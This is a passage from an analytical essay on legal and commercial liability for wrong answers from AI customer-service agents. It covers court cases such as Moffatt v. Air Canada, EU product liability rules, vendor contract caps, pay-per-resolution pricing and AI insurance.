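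They also suggest a "safe harbour", which would reduce liability for vendors that meet certain audit or certification requirements. This would give vendors another reason to submit to a demanding test. But if the certificate covered only a vendor's procedures, the vendor could reduce its liability without making its answers more accurate.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt won compensation for a chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares because he could prove exactly what it had told him. He had booked two flights after his grandmother died in November 2022, and he kept a screenshot in which the chatbot gave him 90 days from the ticket's issue to apply for the reduced fare. According to the page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

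An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

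Moffatt discovered the error, had evidence of its source and was suing a company that could pay, but he still waited 15 months for the decision. Few shoppers would sue and wait that long over $50, so a retailer can expect to pay for only a small share of the losses from such errors.

The decision also gives companies little guidance on how much checking is enough. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal had no testing to assess. A company with records of careful tests might have a better defence, at least where liability depends on negligence.

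### German courts and invented answers

German courts have since held companies responsible without requiring proof of carelessness. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments. Its chatbot had falsely told a user that the company's two directors, both well-known doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website had never made this claim. Aesthetify said a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts.

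The court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. It said the company should have expected customers to ask about the doctors' qualifications and made sure before launch that the chatbot would not invent an answer. After the complaint, Aesthetify had easily fixed the problem with a new instruction and a filter. The court also rejected the company's argument that customers know AI makes mistakes, saying that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than people.

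A consumer association brought this case based on three answers and did not need to find an injured patient. Such associations can therefore question a chatbot much as an auditor would, so finding errors depends less on victims. The court ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus the costs of the case, and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. This gives a company a strong reason to fix reported errors but less reason to look for others.

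Later that month, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. German law usually holds a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). The court reasoned that an overview is a new text containing claims found in none of its sources, so Google is liable for it as its own content.

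Neither ruling is final. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and Google also planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

By June 2026, American courts had not decided a similar case about a company's chatbot, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In July, Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A 2025 California law bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

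All these cases concern plain statements that someone could show to be false. A client who received a poor summary or unsuitable advice would have a harder case, because experts might disagree about whether the AI made an error.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Rulings on chatbots mostly make the deployer pay, but a new European law lets injured people claim directly from the vendor. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they took reasonable care. They cannot use a contract to avoid claims from injured people.

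The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. According to the law firm Covington (2025), property damage of any amount counts. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. The table shows how these rules apply to some possible AI errors.

| What the AI does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
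|---|---|
| Tells a shopper that a sale item cannot be returned | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Leaves a costly clause out of a contract summary | No, for the same reason |
| Controls a medical device and injures the patient through a defect | Yes |
| Deletes a customer's family photographs through a defect | Yes |
| Recommends a charger that ruins a customer's own laptop | Possibly |
| Recommends a charger that ruins a laptop used only for work | No |

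The charger case is uncertain because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. A court would have to decide whether the bad recommendation was only information or showed that the software was defective. Most of the customer-service errors described so far would cost people money without damaging anything, so the directive does little to discourage them.

The directive helps claimants trace a failure to its cause. Companies may have to disclose evidence, and a court can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. These rules don't help someone who never learns that the AI made a mistake.

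A vendor may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Covington lists nine countries that planned to keep this defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. A vendor that ran few tests could not rely on the defence for a fault that better testing would have found.

Many countries were late in adopting the rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting them, 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky (2026),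 in *Neue Produkthaftung*). People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in countries that miss the deadline, victims may have to rely on older laws that don't clearly cover software.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets duties for companies and doesn't itself provide compensation for their customers.

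### What contracts promise

When a customer makes a deployer pay for an error, the deployer's contract with the vendor largely determines how much it can recover. Outsourcing contracts usually divide this risk through some combination of indemnities, liability caps and service credits. Under an indemnity, the supplier pays if an outsider sues the client over certain matters, such as a data leak. A cap limits the supplier's total liability, often to about a year's fees. Service credits reduce the client's bill when the supplier misses a target.

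Credits can be too small to change what the supplier does. Suppose a client pays $200,000 a month and receives a 2 per cent credit, or $4,000, when callers wait too long. Three more agents at $12 an hour would solve the problem but cost about $5,800 a month. The supplier saves about $1,800 a month by leaving callers waiting and giving the client the credit.

A liability cap may not protect a supplier that lies. In 2000 the British broadcaster Sky hired EDS to build a customer-service system under a contract that capped liability at £30 million. An English court ruled in 2010 that the cap did not apply because EDS had fraudulently misrepresented how quickly it could finish. EDS settled for £318 million. An AI vendor that lies about its tests could lose its cap in the same way, while one that admits to testing very little might keep it.

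AI vendors' standard terms put most of the risk of wrong answers on the customer. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users not to rely on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Its business terms limited its total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms made customers responsible for deciding whether an answer was suitable and when a person should review it. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

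At Intercom's prices, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit what a shop on the base plan could recover to $588. A retailer with 100,000 resolved conversations a month could recover up to about $1.2 million, but it would have to show that the vendor had broken a promise. If the vendor never promised accurate answers, a wrong answer may not breach the contract.

In these terms, the vendor says that people should check the AI's answers, but the courts in British Columbia and Hamm said that customers did not have to. Unless the deployer checks the answers itself, it pays when customers rely on wrong ones.

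Vendors accept liability for copyright infringement more readily than for wrong answers. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised many business customers that they will cover claims that the AI's output infringes someone's copyright. This is partly because publishers can search for copied text and afford lawyers, so buyers had good reason to demand the protection. It is also partly because the vendor chooses the training data, whereas a retailer can make an agent inaccurate by giving it an outdated returns page.

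### Paying only for resolved conversations

Some vendors of AI support agents offer a limited kind of warranty by charging only when the agent resolves a conversation. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 per resolution. If a wrong answer costs a shopper $50 and Intercom doesn't charge for it, the saving is only about 2 per cent of the loss, and it goes to the retailer rather than the shopper.

Intercom also counts a conversation as a success if the customer doesn't reply. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 conversations a month end with a wrong answer, and 10 per cent of those shoppers return to the same conversation for more help. Intercom would lose $396 in charges, while shoppers would lose $200,000. Halving the number of wrong answers would recover $198 a month for Intercom, barely enough to pay for an hour or two of an engineer's time.

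The warranty is weakest for the errors a buyer is least able to find. A call centre that met its targets by rushing callers benefited from the same gap between what was measured and the actual result. The definition of "resolved" matters as much as the price, and each way of deciding what counts as resolved has its own problem.

| Who or what decides that a conversation is resolved | Main problem |
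|---|---|
| The customer, by confirming it | Many satisfied customers never reply, and some confirm wrong answers |
| The customer, by staying silent | Counts people who gave up or believed a wrong answer |
| The vendor's AI | Can share the agent's errors, and the vendor earns more if it is lenient |
| The retailer | Pays less whenever it says no |
| An independent reviewer of a random sample | Costs money and has to know the right answer |

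A warranty based on the last method could work even if shoppers noticed nothing. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of the 100,000 resolved conversations for $450, and the vendor agrees to pay $5 for each wrong answer in the full 100,000, as estimated from the sample. With an error rate of 4 per cent, the reviewer would find about 12 errors and the vendor would owe $20,000. Cutting the rate to 1 per cent would reduce the payment to $5,000, so the vendor would gain $15,000 a month from better accuracy instead of a few hundred dollars.

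This warranty would also help buyers tell accurate vendors from inaccurate ones before signing. A vendor with an error rate of 10 per cent would expect to owe $50,000 a month, half its revenue from the contract, so it would probably refuse or raise its price. Under the warranty in Intercom's pricing, both vendors lose so little from wrong answers that buyers can learn almost nothing about their accuracy from the offer.

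With 300 reviews, chance could make a typical month's bill $6,000 too high or too low, though these differences would tend to average out over a year. The vendor and the retailer would also argue about whose fault an error was. If the vendor paid for every wrong answer, the retailer would have less reason to keep its returns page up to date, so the contract would have to exclude errors that came from the retailer's own documents.

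### What insurers cover

A deployer can try to insure the losses its vendor won't cover, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had earlier drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. In July 2026, Claims Journal ran a headline about growing interest in AI exclusions.

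General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. If a retailer's AI agent misstates its refund policy, the retailer is more likely to need cover for professional errors. An older policy that doesn't mention AI may cover the mistake anyway, although the insurer didn't price in that risk. Reed Smith advises companies to check the exclusions in several kinds of policy before the new European rules take effect.

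Other insurers and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate see AI as a new market. Munich Re, a German insurer, has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy through underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025.

Specialist insurers generally examine an AI system before covering it. Armilla assesses how well the system works, and its policy can pay out if performance later falls below that level. If an agent's accuracy fell from 95 per cent in the assessment to 85 per cent, the policy might pay out. It might not do so for an agent that was 85 per cent accurate from the start, although that agent's customers would receive just as many wrong answers. Such a policy protects buyers against a decline in quality, but they still have to decide whether the original quality was good enough.

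### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers have inspected other dangerous technologies to reduce claims. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started in 1866 and sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Fire insurers helped finance Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894. An insurer has a better incentive to inspect carefully than a certifier hired by the vendor, because the insurer pays part of the cost if it approves a dangerous product.

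Insurers can also solve the problem of who pays for a test. In the earlier example, a fault in a shared agent cost each of 1,000 retailers $500. A $5,000 test could find the fault, but no single retailer would buy it. An insurer that covered only 11 of these retailers against the loss would save $5,500 in claims by running the test once.

Catalini and colleagues expect this role to become valuable as AI makes work cheap and trust in the results scarce. They predict that companies will sell "Liability-as-a-Service", in which a firm guarantees AI's work and pays if it fails. Investors would value the firm partly by how well it could price unlikely disasters and survive them.

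However, a liability insurer has no reason to prevent losses that nobody claims for. If only one wrong answer in ten leads to payment, the insurer expects to pay $0.20 per contact, as the uninsured retailer did, so it would not require a $0.50 check of every answer either. It might require a $450 sample, because that costs less than half a cent per contact when an agent handles 100,000 contacts a month.

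Insurance can even lead buyers to check AI less. A retailer with full cover and a fixed premium has no financial reason to prevent its AI agent's errors, since the insurer pays for all of them. Insurers can limit this by making the retailer pay the first part of each claim, or by charging less if the retailer tests its agent regularly.

Insurers need data on past losses to set the right premium, and they have little for AI. Even an insurer with 1,000 similar policies and ten claims in a year could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true average was between about 5 and 18 claims a year. By the time it had several years of data, its clients would be using different models.

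Losses that strike many clients at once are harder still to insure. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, its payments will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the retailers all use the same agent and claims arise only from faults that affect them all, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The insurer could cap its total payments. It could also spread its business across different models, but most prominent agents run on only three model families, and different models often share errors.

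Insurers also compete on price. An insurer that ignores a disaster expected once in 20 years has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Meanwhile, it can offer lower premiums and demand fewer tests than a careful rival. Clients who care mainly about cost will choose it, and they may not learn that it lacks the money to pay until they all claim at once.
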